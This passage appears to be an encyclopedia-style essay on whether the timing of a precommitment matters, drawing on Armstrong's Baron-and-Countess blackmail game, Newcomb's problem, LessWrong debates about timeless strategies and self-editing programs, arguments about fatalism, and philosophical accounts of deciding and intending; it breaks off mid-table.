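# Does it matter when a precommitment is made?

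## Strategies, commitments and the question of timing

Precommitment means settling now what one will do later, firmly enough that one does it even if another act looks better when the time comes. The social theorist Jon Elster, who discussed it in the title essay of *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), also calls it self-binding. His title refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Economists and psychologists study precommitment in people who distrust their own future selves. Game theorists study it because a party that visibly limits its own options can change what others do. In decision theory, the study of rational choice, it appears mostly in thought experiments where somebody predicts a person's choice and acts on the prediction.

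Decision theorists disagree about whether it matters when a person makes a precommitment. A small blackmail game prompted one of the sharper exchanges on the question.

### The Baron and the Countess

Stuart Armstrong (2010), in *The Blackmail Equation*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, imagines a Countess who has had an affair with a Baron. The Baron threatens to reveal the affair unless she pays him. (Armstrong credits the model to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had presented it at a decision theory workshop.) If the affair became public, each would lose 100 units of utility, which decision theorists use to measure how much a person wants an outcome. If she pays, she loses 10 units and he gains 10. Each cell below gives the Baron's payoff and then hers.

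| | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Baron reveals** | −90, −110 | −100, −100 |
| **Baron keeps silent** | 10, −10 | 0, 0 |

The Countess has only two options, but the Baron acts after seeing whether she paid, so he can choose among four rules for responding, which Armstrong calls tactics.

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she does not | Her best reply | Payoffs (Baron, Countess) |
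|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | reveal | silent | do not pay | 0, 0 |
| Blabbermouth | reveal | reveal | do not pay | −100, −100 |
| Not-a-word | silent | silent | do not pay | 0, 0 |
| Blackmail | silent | reveal | pay | 10, −10 |

To pick a tactic, the Baron has to predict the Countess, who is trying to predict him. He avoids what looks like an endless regress by supposing, for each tactic in turn, that she already takes it as settled that he will follow it, and then working out her best reply. If he follows the blabbermouth tactic, she may as well keep her money, since the affair will come out anyway. If he follows anti-blackmail or not-a-word, she is safe so long as she pays nothing. If he follows the blackmail tactic, paying leaves her 10 worse off and refusing leaves her 100 worse off, so she pays. The Baron gains only from the blackmail tactic, so he adopts it.

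The Baron's threat depends on the Countess taking his tactic as fixed. A Baron who has not committed to anything does what suits him once he has her answer. If she has refused, he loses 100 by revealing the affair and nothing by staying silent. If she has paid, revealing it turns his gain of 10 into a loss of 90. He stays silent either way, and a Countess who knows this won't pay. So the threat works only if the Baron would reveal the affair after a refusal, even though he would by then much rather not. Armstrong points out that a committed Baron loses nothing by this, because the Countess pays and he never has to carry out the threat, so he could just as well threaten to burn down his own palace.

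One reader of the post objected that Armstrong had assumed away the hard part, since people find it extremely difficult to commit credibly to an act they would clearly rather not perform. The objection is fair as a comment on actual blackmailers. The game shows only what such a commitment would be worth to somebody who had it, not that it is easy to make.

Other readers asked why the Countess couldn't have committed herself never to give in to blackmail. One answered that whoever precommits first wins, so that a vow she makes after the Baron has bound himself is useless. Another replied that there is no "first" in precommitting, because an agent's makeup already determines what it will do.

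### Strategy and precommitment

Part of that disagreement is about words. In game theory, a strategy is a complete programme of play. By the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, it tells a player which action to take at every point where she could have to choose. This includes points the game never reaches. Decision theorists often call the same thing a "policy". The Baron's blackmail tactic is a strategy in this sense. It includes an instruction to reveal the affair if the Countess refuses to pay, and he never has to carry out that instruction because it makes her pay.

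If the Countess learns the Baron's tactic before she answers, she has strategies too. Each strategy specifies one of two replies to each of his four tactics, so she has sixteen strategies. Armstrong's Countess in effect follows the strategy of paying a blackmailer and nobody else. It differs from the strategy of always refusing only in her reply to a blackmailer.

On the definition above, to precommit is to settle in advance on an act that may look worse than the alternatives when the time comes. The Baron does this when he decides that he will reveal the affair if he is refused. In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling treats the same gap between earlier and later preferences as a problem of self-command. He considers decisions about such things as staying awake or spending on binges, where a person wants one thing beforehand and another at the moment of action.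 Unlike someone whose preferences stay the same, such a person has a reason to make the final decision early, if he can, and rule out changing his mind, because he knows he will otherwise choose differently on the day.

LessWrong's reference page *Pre-Commitment* explains that game theorists often think of commitment purely in terms of incentives. On this view, a person has committed to a course once the penalty for leaving it outweighs anything he could gain by leaving. The Baron might deposit 101 units with a notary and agree to forfeit them if he keeps quiet after a refusal. He would then lose 101 by keeping quiet and 100 by revealing, so he would reveal. He might instead simply decide to reveal if refused and stick to that decision, without setting up a penalty. Philosophers disagree about whether the decision alone gives him any reason to follow through, but if he does follow through,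 and the Countess can tell that he will, the decision serves him as well as the deposit.

The same page distinguishes *formal* from *effective* pre-commitment. A formal pre-commitment is a visible step, such as a public statement, a deposit, or (for a computer program) a rewriting of its own source code. An effective pre-commitment is whatever one is in fact going to do. In a deterministic universe, our acts were always going to happen, and an observer who knew our state and surroundings in enough detail could have predicted them. A formal pre-commitment is made at a particular time, while an effective one has existed for as long as the causes of the act. Two people who both say "precommitment" may therefore mean different things, one an event and the other a standing fact, and some of the quarrel under Armstrong's post comes from this.

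Commitments also differ in scope. A *specific precommitment* ties the agent to one act in one foreseen situation, as when the Countess resolves not to pay Baron Chastity if he threatens to expose the affair. She can make it only after the possibility has occurred to her. A *general precommitment* is a commitment to do, in any situation, whatever it would have been best to have committed to doing. The Countess can make one without ever having heard of the Baron. When his letter arrives, she asks which commitment would have served her best and acts as though she had made it.

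That may not mean refusing every blackmailer. The commenter who first raised the idea thought that such a Countess would refuse a blackmailer who would not have threatened her had he known she would never pay, and would pay one who would have tried regardless. But she would refuse even the second kind if he, or somebody else, had made him reckless in order to profit from her leniency. What a general precommitment requires thus depends on facts about the other party that the agent may learn only after the threat is made.

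### Four dates

"When did she commit?" can be a request for any of four pieces of information, and arguments about timing tend to slide between them.

The *date of adoption* is the time at which an agent comes to have a strategy. Suppose the Countess spends Monday wondering whether to refuse all blackmail, and on Tuesday resolves that she will. Then Tuesday is her date of adoption, for those who accept that such dates exist.

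The *date of exposure* is the time at which another party observes, predicts or copies the strategy. If the Countess tells nobody of her resolution until Thursday, it cannot deter a Baron who binds himself to his threat on Wednesday. Exposure can also come before adoption. An old friend of hers might have foreseen on Sunday exactly what she would resolve on Tuesday. Game theorists have long treated exposure as what determines the order of play. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two competing firms, one of which commits to its marketing campaign months before the other. If neither knows the other's plan when it chooses its own, they are still playing a simultaneous game.

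The *standpoint* is the state of information from which somebody judges which strategy is best. It is often earlier than the agent's current state of information, so people mistake it for the date of a commitment, but the agent need not have committed to anything then. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe the *ex ante* ("from before") perspective by asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier, possibly hypothetical, point before it faced the decision problem.

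Which of the Countess's sixteen strategies is best can depend on when they are evaluated. Suppose someone is advising her before the Baron has chosen his tactic, and assumes that he will read her strategy correctly and then choose. If her strategy is to pay blackmailers, he blackmails her and she ends with −10. If it is to refuse in every case, blackmail would bring him −100, so he leaves her alone and she ends with 0. Refusal is therefore the better strategy. Now suppose the Countess has already received the threat and the Baron is certain to carry it out if she refuses. Paying leaves her with −10 and refusing leaves her with −100. Refusing a blackmailer is now badly wrong, although it was right from the earlier standpoint, and she need not have adopted or announced anything in between.

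The last date is the *date of the act*, when she pays or refuses and when he speaks or keeps quiet. It is seldom in dispute.

The slogan that whoever precommits first wins also depends on when a commitment is exposed, even though it reads as a claim about when one is adopted. The commenter who put it forward explained that the Countess's commitment makes sense only if the Baron *knows* about it before he announces his threat.

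### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists have mostly argued about these matters through a different example, Newcomb's problem, which stipulates that exposure comes before the act. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) recounts how Nozick returned to it in 1974 and 1993.

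An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast her choice. If he expected her to one-box, he put the million in the opaque box, and if he expected her to two-box, he left it empty. She knows all this, and nothing she does now will change what the box contains.

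| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two respectable ways of reasoning lead to opposite choices. In each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. An option that is better in every possible state of the world *dominates* its rival, and it seems absurd to choose a dominated option. But people who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

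Dominance reasoning can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is a waste of effort whether he is going to pass his exam or fail it, so he should not study. He ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. The usual remedy is to compare the *expected utilities* of the acts. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome if one performs the act. But "the probability of that outcome if one performs the act" can be read in two ways.

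*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) reads it as an ordinary conditional probability: how likely is the state, given the news that I have done this? With S for the states and u for the value of an outcome, the quantity to maximise is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S).

Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the world. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the figure used in a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. One-boxing then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box, and would do so even if the predictor were far less accurate. At 75 per cent accuracy, Cooper and colleagues put the values at $750,000 and $251,000. The two options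 have equal expected value only at an accuracy of 50.05 per cent.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) reads the phrase as a question about influence: how likely is it that the state *would* hold if I *were* to do this? Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who set out the contrast between the theories in 1978, wrote the quantity as

U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A and S),

where "A > S" abbreviates "if I did A, S would be the case". The best act is the one whose effects are best in expectation. The agent's choice cannot reach back and change the prediction, so the probability that the opaque box is full, call it p, is the same whichever act she considers. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 plus $1,000. Whatever p may be, the causal decision theorist takes both boxes. The student who wants to pass gets sound advice from the same formula, because studying really does affect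 whether he passes.

The case for CDT is strongest when an act is evidence of a bad outcome but does not cause it. Suppose that a hidden medical condition causes both an illness and a liking for some harmless pleasure. Indulging is evidence of the illness, but abstaining would not make anybody healthier, so it seems foolish to give up the pleasure just to avoid bad news. Causal decision theorists think that one-boxing is the same mistake with more at stake. Their critics ask why one-boxers end up richer if two-boxing is rational. The standard reply is that Newcomb's problem is an unusual situation that rewards irrationality, and the dispute remains unresolved. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0 per cent of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey favoured taking both boxes and 31.2 per cent favoured taking one.

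The timing of the predictor's forecast makes Newcomb's problem relevant to precommitment. Two-boxers typically grant that a person could have secured the million by committing to one box before the forecast, but they insist that afterwards it is too late. One-boxers think the million is still within reach after the forecast, since anyone who takes the single box will almost certainly find the money inside.

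## The argument that a strategy has no date, and the objection to it

Two-boxers and one-boxers agree that a person could commit to one box before the forecast. The commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* who denied that there is any "first" in precommitting would have disagreed, because on this commenter's view nobody commits to anything at a particular time. The commenter gave the reasons piecemeal in a long exchange with another commenter, FAWS, and they amount to the following argument.

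1. An agent's source code determines what the agent will do in every situation it might meet.
2. What the agent would do in every situation is its strategy. That is a fact about the agent, and facts do not change.
3. To make a precommitment, the agent would have to change its strategy.
4. So no agent ever makes a precommitment. It can only discover what its strategy already is, and tell other people.

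Source code is the text of a computer program. Armstrong's readers had programs in mind because his post treats the Baron and the Countess as simple algorithms. The phrase is a metaphor when applied to people. When somebody asked what it stood for, one participant suggested a brain, a clockwork mechanism or the tape of a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer).

The argument still allows announcements to matter, because an announcement happens at a particular time and can change what the listener does. This is why FAWS's opponent kept suggesting that people who talk of precommitting really mean signalling. FAWS rejected the suggestion, having first worked out the idea while thinking about time travel, where there is nobody to signal to and pretending does not work. For FAWS, to precommit was to decide not to change one's mind later, in such a way that one sticks to the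 decision. FAWS added that if the agent's original code already implied that decision, the agent came into existence precommitted, and the opponent asked how it could be otherwise.

### A strategy one has only considered

FAWS accepted that having decided something is a fact about one's strategy, but replied that before deciding, one was at most considering that strategy. The opponent answered that determinism does not allow a decision to magically make a strategy one's own. FAWS responded with an example. Someone is considering a strategy of giving up his life in certain circumstances, but has not committed himself to it when those circumstances suddenly arise. He loses his nerve and stays alive. Five minutes later he has made up his mind, the same circumstances arise, and this time he gives up his life (or so FAWS hoped, being unsure of managing a commitment that strong). This requires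 no mysterious kind of free will, since the man's state changed before he acted differently.

The same point applies to the Countess who wavers on Monday and resolves on Tuesday to refuse all blackmail. She pays if the Baron's threat reaches her on Monday but refuses if it reaches her on Wednesday.

FAWS also gave an example from personal experience. In the thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, a stranger asks for money because of how a coin fell. FAWS felt committed to paying on first reading about it, because of those speculations about time travel a couple of years before. Earlier than that, FAWS would have refused if pressed for an instant answer, and could not say what the answer would have been with unlimited time to think. People probably adopt most of their strategies like this, without noting the day, even though they would have refused at one time and paid at a later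 one.

### Three readings of "strategy"

The word "strategy" appears in premises 2 and 3, and the conclusion follows only if the word means the same thing in both. It could mean an abstract rule, a dated fact about a person, or everything a program would ever do.

On the first reading, a strategy is an abstract rule, which is what game theorists since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern have meant by the word. Mathematically, it is a function that assigns an act to each situation. Functions have no dates, so premise 2 is true. Let *f* be the Countess's strategy of paying a blackmailer and nobody else, and let *g* be her strategy of always refusing. These functions are not facts about the Countess. Her code determines whether she follows *f*, but not what *f* is. She can precommit without changing either function, because she only has to stop following *f* and start following *g*. Premise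 3 is therefore false on this reading.

Suppose instead that a strategy is a dated fact, such as the fact that at 11 a.m. on Tuesday the Countess follows *g*. Write s(t) for the function that she follows at time t. On Tuesday morning she makes up her mind at 10.30, so that

s(10.00) = *f* and s(11.00) = *g*.

With its date included, each equation is true at all times, both before and after that date, so premise 2 holds for each one. It doesn't follow that s has the same value all morning, and in this case it doesn't. Similarly, it will always be true that the air was 4 degrees at dawn and 15 degrees at noon, even though the temperature changed between those times.

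FAWS's opponent came close to saying this. The opponent wrote that one can't change reality but can make something change in time, and that both the single instants and the whole shape of the change are fixed facts. FAWS gave the example of moving a book from a bookcase to a desk, which changes where the book is but not where it was always going to be two minutes later. Precommitting likewise requires s to take different values at different times, but it doesn't require any dated equation to stop being true. Premise 3 is false here as well.

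Premise 1 needs some care on the dated reading. The Countess's code at 11 a.m. may well determine what she would do at 11 a.m., if the world is deterministic and "code" covers everything about her that affects her conduct. Her code at 10 a.m. does not determine this on its own, because she might read a letter or hear a good argument in the intervening hour, and the 10 a.m. code determines only how she would respond to each.

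The timeless argument is strongest if a strategy means everything the agent's original program would do, over every course of experience it could have. This is close to what LessWrong's reference page calls effective pre-commitment. A decision at 10.30 cannot alter such a strategy, because making that decision is part of what the program does. The Countess's lifelong strategy, *h*, was in place before Monday and is still in place on Wednesday.

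But *h* has to cover a great many situations, and two of them are receiving the threat on Monday and receiving it on Wednesday. These count as different situations because the program has been through more by Wednesday. So

*h*(threat on Monday) = pay and *h*(threat on Wednesday) = refuse.

The date of adoption remains, but as part of the strategy's contents instead of its history. The instructions in *h* switch from paying to refusing on Tuesday, and a Baron deciding when to write his letter would want to know that. Likewise, the man in FAWS's example has a single lifelong strategy, which includes losing his nerve if the circumstances arise now and going through with it if they arise in five minutes.

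| What "strategy" means | Does the code determine it? | Is it unchanging? | Would precommitting have to change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An abstract rule | No, only whether the agent follows it | Yes | No, the agent takes up a different rule |
| The fact that she follows the rule at 11 a.m. | Yes, if the code is her whole state at 11 a.m. | Yes | No, deciding at 10.30 helps to make it a fact |
| Everything her original program would ever do | Yes, given her experiences and a program that reaches an answer | Yes | No, deciding is a step in the program |
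| The rule she is following now | Yes, if the code is her whole state now | No | Yes |

The last row gives the ordinary sense, in which a person can have one strategy on Monday and another on Wednesday. FAWS used the word in this sense. It is the only sense in which premise 3 is true and the only one in which premise 2 is false, so no single sense makes both premises true. The argument seems to work because "your strategy is a fact, and facts don't change" makes the reader think of a dated or lifelong fact, while "precommitting would change your strategy" is about what the person is currently disposed to do.

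### Programs, and finding out what one will do

The commenters had some justification for thinking of whole programs, because the formal model that Armstrong added to his post consists of two programs. The Baron's program takes the Countess's code as its input. If that code would accept his behaviour as a fixed fact, his program compares the four tactics and selects the best one for him. The Countess's program first checks whether anything she knows already implies his tactic. If nothing does, it runs his code until it finds the tactic, then picks whichever of paying and refusing leaves her better off. The model has no clock and neither program edits itself, so this Baron's commitment is the tactic that his program produces, and it makes no sense to ask when he made it.

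A commenter on a later post, *Can a pre-commitment to not give in to blackmail be...*, took the same approach further by replacing a crime boss and a mayor with pairs of short programs that output 1 or 0. An output of 1 means blackmailing for the boss and giving in for the mayor. If the boss's program always outputs 1 and the mayor's always outputs 0, the boss blackmails the mayor, the mayor refuses, and nobody needs to ask who committed first. The commenter remarked that there is no "commitment" primitive, meaning no basic operation of committing beyond what the programs do.

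But one of the pairs is a problem for premise 1. Each program begins by running the other to see how it would respond, which means running itself again, and so on, so neither ever produces an output. The code is complete, yet it does not determine what either party does about blackmail. Armstrong had warned that his own programs could get stuck in such loops against other opponents. The later commenter thought that real agents would notice the waste and eventually have to make some choice. That is plausible, but the moment when an agent stops simulating and chooses is an event in time, and the timeless argument was supposed to work without such events.

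Even a program that does reach an answer takes time to reach it. A commenter on Armstrong's post used "precommitting" to mean becoming aware that one's code will certainly do a particular thing. The commenter pointed out that nobody knows his own code completely, and that knowing the code would not mean knowing all its outputs at once. Time therefore matters, because the Baron has to work out what he would do, partly by simulating himself, before he can sincerely threaten anything.

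This proposal fits the timeless argument's conclusion that we only discover our strategies, but it makes that conclusion much less surprising. The word "discover" suggests that the answer was there independently of the search. But the Countess discovers that she will refuse by working out that refusing is best, and working that out leads her to refuse. FAWS's opponent similarly described the discovery as finding the way to win "and so the thing to do", and someone who finds that out and then does it has made a decision.

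### Agents that edit themselves

Another participant disputed the claim, made in support of premise 1, that an agent can't influence its own code. A program can open its own source file, edit it, recompile it and run the new version. The Baron consists of quarks, which obey the ordinary laws of physics, so it must be possible to rearrange him into a Baron who would carry out his threat.

FAWS's opponent didn't deny that such edits happen but found them uninteresting. The opponent held that the original code is what matters, because it led to the edit, and that the edited version is only evidence about the original, perhaps not very good evidence. The other participant replied that the original is no longer running, and that the Baron could destroy every copy of it if he liked.

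Each of them was right about a different question. A Countess who wants to know what the Baron will do if she refuses needs the edited code, because that is what will be running when he hears her answer. A Countess who is deciding how to treat barons in general has reason to care about the original, because if she pays barons who have rewritten themselves to extort her, barons will rewrite themselves. The participant who brought up editing accepted this second point, reasoning that a wise Countess would not pay and that the Baron, knowing this, would choose to leave his code alone. But the participant insisted that this would still be a choice, and one open to the Baron. The disagreement about which code counts therefore does not show that editing is impossible or that it has no date.

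The notion of "original code" is also doubtful for human beings. As one commenter observed, ordinary computer programs keep instructions and data apart, but brains separate them much less clearly, and in some sense the Baron's code changes whenever he learns anything. If learning changes the code, people change their code constantly, and the claim that they can't influence it is false. If learning only adds data, the Countess's original code is whatever she had as a newborn, and it has almost no bearing on blackmail without the thirty years of experience she has gained since, which include Tuesday morning.

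In another LessWrong discussion, *Aren't you just neglecting that humans can't self-modify much?*, a commenter agreed that people can't rewrite themselves much but thought that little followed from it. Many people are already disposed not to negotiate in certain situations. Such a person doesn't change when she refuses, though she would if she gave way because she accepted a naive decision theory on which negotiating was rational. The timeless description fits her because she never adopts the strategy of refusing. It doesn't fit the Countess who wavered on Monday. Whether a person's strategy has a date of adoption therefore depends on her history, and no general argument about facts or code can settle it in advance.

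### Sea battles and doctors

An older argument uses an unchanging truth in much the same way. In the ninth chapter of *De Interpretatione*, Aristotle asks whether every statement about the future must already be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on fatalism gives the example of two people speaking in 1900, one saying that a sea battle will take place on 1 January 2100 and the other that it will not. If every statement is either true or false, one of them spoke the truth in 1900. By 2100 their remarks are long past, and nobody can alter the past. So it seems that nobody can do anything about the battle either, whichever of them was right. According to the encyclopedia's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, the ancient arguments of this family differ in detail but all start from the *principle of bivalence*, which holds that every statement, including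 any about the future, is either true or false.

The argument under Armstrong's post is close to the sea battle argument, with the Countess's refusal in place of the battle. FAWS's opponent argued that a decision is a timeless fact about one's strategy, since looking at it from ten years ago does not change it.

The two arguments assume different views of time. According to the lecture notes *Fatalism and Tenseless time*, classic arguments such as Aristotle's start from a tensed view, on which it is already true now that the battle will happen. On a tenseless view, events are simply earlier or later than one another and none is objectively present. The notes include among the eternal facts the fact that the whole series of events is as it is. FAWS's opponent made a tenseless claim in describing the whole shape of a process of change as fixed. The notes present the tenseless version as the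 best argument for fatalism.

One long-standing reply is that the future is open, so it is neither true nor false that the admirals will fight until they decide. Applied to the Countess, this means that at 10 a.m. there was not yet a fact about which strategy she would be following at 11 a.m. FAWS's opponent had suspected FAWS of believing this, but FAWS called the idea needlessly complicated and said it made no sense. The objection to the timeless argument does not depend on an open future, which helps FAWS because that doctrine about time is contentious.

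Another reply takes no side on the nature of time. *Fatalism*, a chapter on the philosopher Gabriel Uzquiano's teaching site, traces the mistake to confusing truth with necessity. Let P be the statement that there will be a sea battle. It is necessary that if P is true, there will be a sea battle. This is a logical truth, written □(P → P), where □ means "necessarily". The fatalist needs P → □P, the claim that if P is true then P is necessary, which doesn't follow from □(P → P). Likewise, it is necessary that if the Countess is going to refuse on Wednesday, she will refuse on Wednesday, but it doesn't follow that she would have refused whatever she had done on Tuesday.

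The *idle argument*, or lazy argument, which Cicero discusses in *On Fate*, best illustrates that last point. The argument is that if you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, calling one won't help, so there is no point in calling one. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus answered that the doctor's visit may be fated along with the recovery. It may always have been true that the patient would get better *because* he sent for a doctor. Likewise, it was always true that the Countess would resolve on Tuesday to refuse on Wednesday, and that she would then refuse, but she would have paid if she had not made that resolution.

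The comparison should not make the view of FAWS's opponent seem cruder than it was. The Blog of the APA's *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019) objects that critics often attack fatalists for believing that human choices have no influence on the future, which is not the point in dispute. It prefers John Martin Fischer's definition, on which fatalism means that, as a matter of logic or concepts, agents are never free to do anything other than what they actually do. Chrysippus's answer does not refute fatalism in that sense. Someone can believe that the Countess was never free to do otherwise on Tuesday and also that what she did on Tuesday is the reason she refused on Wednesday. FAWS's opponent seems to have believed something similar, having also written that facts about what an agent does depend on the agent's code and are under its control. But a date of adoption requires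 only that kind of dependence, just as a thermostat can be turned down at a particular time without having free will.

Precommitment adds one complication that the sea battle lacks. The true remark of 1900 had no effect on any admiral, but if a friend of the Countess foresees her resolution and tells the Baron, he may act on that information before she makes up her mind. Her decision then comes too late to influence what he has done, because the information reached him first, not because the prediction was true.

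### What the commenters settled

The example of the man who lost his nerve settled part of the dispute. FAWS's opponent now saw another reading of the claim that the strategy "would not have been your strategy" earlier. On this reading, the agent was not following strategy X at 10 a.m., decided at 10.30 to follow it, and was following it at 11 a.m. FAWS said that this resolved the disagreement. The opponent attributed the earlier suspicion to a common mistake. People can change their minds about what to do at 11 a.m., so they are tempted to think they can also change the fact of what happens at 11 a.m. The opponent preferred to treat what one follows at 10 a.m. and what one follows at 11 a.m. as two separate facts, neither of which changes.

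This concedes most of what the objection in FAWS required. If the agent follows different strategies at 10 a.m. and 11 a.m., it must have adopted the second one in between. But the opponent added that the original disagreement, about whether anyone can be "first" to precommit, was still open.

In another branch of the discussion, FAWS made a concession of comparable size, that the precise timing of a precommitment does not matter if it is fully general and the agent makes it before the parties have even learned of each other. FAWS thought this obvious, and the other side agreed. Suppose the Baron first hears of the Countess on Wednesday and studies her before deciding whether to write. He will find the same woman whether she settled on her general rule on Tuesday or at the age of twelve. LessWrong's reference page gives a similar impression of Newcomb's problem, where a precommitment earns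 the million as long as the predictor can read it, and binds as long as the person follows through, so the person can adopt it at any time before the predictor's reading.

Both conditions in the concession are needed. The two sides accepted that timing matters for a specific precommitment, such as the Countess's vow not to pay Baron Chastity. She could make it too late, after he has bound himself, or too early. If she vows unconditionally to refuse him and then learns that he would have threatened her regardless, she is committed to losing 100 when she could have lost 10. A general rule avoids this second danger because her response under it depends on what she learns. The other condition is needed because if the Baron studies her on Wednesday and finds that she pays, she can still expect his letter after adopting a general rule on Thursday, and the concession doesn't settle what she should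 do when it arrives.

They continued to disagree about whether the idea of a specific precommitment is useful. FAWS's opponent thought it misleading, because it suggests an extra restriction on what one may do, and an agent with a sound general strategy has no such restriction. FAWS thought that humans benefit from making specific precommitments on top of the general one, because of their psychological effect. The opponent accepted this for humans but not for rational agents. Yet the same branch of the discussion contains the suggestion that an agent whose precommitments respond to everything it learns would have only "blank" areas left, where it has not yet decided its strategy. That is hard to reconcile with premise 1, because code that had already determined everything would leave no blanks, and an agent that does have blanks fills them in at some time.

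The participant who had brought up self-editing never reached agreement with FAWS's opponent. When challenged to name a fact they disagreed about, this participant answered that agents can modify their code and make precommitments, but granted that the two of them would probably predict the same behaviour in any given encounter. The opponent asked how, in that case, they could disagree.

The opponent would have a good case for calling the rest of the dispute verbal if only predictions mattered. But the opponent also called the distinction between a decision that somebody made and one that nobody made "superficial", and that is a claim about reasons as much as about behaviour. Suppose two women will both refuse the Baron. One resolved last year to refuse, after thinking it through, and the other has never thought about blackmail. An observer who knew them well would predict the same of both.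 It could still be true that when the letter comes, only the first woman has an earlier decision to stand by, and that this gives her a reason to refuse that the other lacks.

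## Deciding as an event, and whether an old decision binds

Suppose a woman resolved last year to refuse the Baron. Whether that resolution gives her a reason to refuse him now depends on what a decision is and how much of it remains when the letter comes.

In *Free Will and Science*, Alfred Mele describes deciding to do something as a momentary mental action, that of forming an intention to do it, or giving "executive assent to a first-person plan of action". Deliberation may go on for weeks before the decision, but the intention begins in the act of deciding, so the Countess intends to refuse from 10.30 on Tuesday, when she makes up her mind. Mele calls a decision to act straight away *proximal* and a decision to act later *distal*. Someone who precommits simply by making up her mind makes a distal decision.

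Not every intention starts with a decision. Mele gives the example of Al, who unlocks his office door every morning. Al intends to unlock it, but he has no doubts about whether to, so he never decides to. He might have decided if he had heard a fight inside. A woman who finds it unthinkable to pay a blackmailer may likewise have come to intend not to pay without ever deciding, so no act of hers would show when the intention began.

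Some philosophers deny that deciding is an action. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, suggests a possible reason. A basketball player attempting a hook shot knows what he is trying to do, and this knowledge guides his movements, but someone about to decide usually intends only to decide *what to do*, which cannot guide her towards one option rather than another. Galen Strawson accordingly compares most decisions to a reflex, and Wayne Wu treats them as the automatic end of deliberation. Shepherd himself thinks that skill in deliberating gives people enough control for their decisions to count as actions. Whether deciding is an action may affect how much credit the Countess deserves for her resolution, but it doesn't affect when she adopted it, because she has had the intention since Tuesday even if it merely came to her then.

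Benjamin Libet tried to measure when a decision happens. He asked people to flex a wrist whenever they liked and to report, from a fast-moving clock, when they first became aware of the decision or urge to do so. The reported moment came about 200 milliseconds before the muscle moved, but a change in brain activity began about 550 milliseconds before. Libet concluded that the brain decides before the person knows it. Mele objects that the equipment saved a recording only when a muscle moved, so nobody knows how often the early activity occurred without a movement following. He also cites a reaction-time study in which people's muscles responded, on average, 231 milliseconds after a signal, which suggests that an intention to move now needs much less than 550 milliseconds to take effect. Even if Libet is right, people misjudge the time of a decision by about a third of a second, which would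 hardly matter for a precommitment.

A decision also differs from a forecast of that decision, which bears on the claim that people merely discover their strategies. Hieronymi's draft paper *Prediction and Decision* (2026) imagines someone whose best friend is confident that she will adopt a child. She trusts her friend and believes that she will adopt. But she does not yet see the reasons for adopting as her friend expects her to, and she has not yet decided. Predicting answers the question of what she will do, which is settled by evidence, while deciding answers the question of what to do, which is settled by considerations in favour of adopting. Hieronymi adds that being certain of one's decision does not prevent one from making it. The old friend who foresees on Sunday what the Countess will resolve on Tuesday could therefore tell her, and she would still have to resolve to do it.

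### Between the decision and the act

Michael Bratman argues in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* that people settle some matters early, in outline, because they have little time and attention for deliberating and need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. They fill in the details as they go. Once the Countess has decided to refuse, she can stop weighing the question, draft her reply and think about what to tell her husband. She could not do this if she reopened the question every hour, so an intention has to be *stable*, which for Bratman means that it rationally resists reconsideration.

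People often carry on out of habit, without deliberating about whether to reconsider. Bratman judges such cases at two levels. A habit is reasonable if having it serves the person well in the long run, and a particular failure to reconsider is reasonable if it comes from a reasonable habit. He applies this reasoning only to cases without deliberation, to avoid the charge of "rule-worship" that J. J. C. Smart brought against some moral theories. Rule-worship means sticking to a rule when one can see that breaking it would be better. A useful habit can therefore excuse the Countess for not reconsidering, but it does little to justify sticking to her decision once she has reconsidered and found that paying is better.

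An intention can also survive without leading to the act. Schwenkler (2024), in *How Temptation Works*, describes a morning on which he has decided to finish part of a paper before noon. He might give up the plan and watch football. Or he might keep the plan but fetch coffee, tidy his bibliography and stare at his bookshelf, believing all along that he is getting on with the work. In that case he violates his decision without revising it, which is possible because the decision left open which acts would count as carrying it out. Similarly, the Countess might hold to her resolution never to give in to blackmail, yet give the Baron a small sum and call it a loan. A strategy in the game theorist's sense leaves no such gaps, but people rarely decide on anything so complete.

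### Intending, resolving, paying a forfeit, having no choice

The Countess can do more than intend to refuse. The table lists four things she might do on Tuesday, from weakest to strongest. Suppose the Baron will certainly carry out his threat, so she loses 100 if she refuses and 10 if she pays.

| Way of adopting the policy | What she does on Tuesday | How she might still come to pay |
|---|---|---|
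| Intending | Decides to refuse | She reconsiders and prefers to pay |
| Resolving | Decides to refuse, and to stand by this even if she later prefers to pay | Her resolve fails |
| Attaching a penalty | Deposits 91 units, which she forfeits if she pays | Refusing becomes even more costly |
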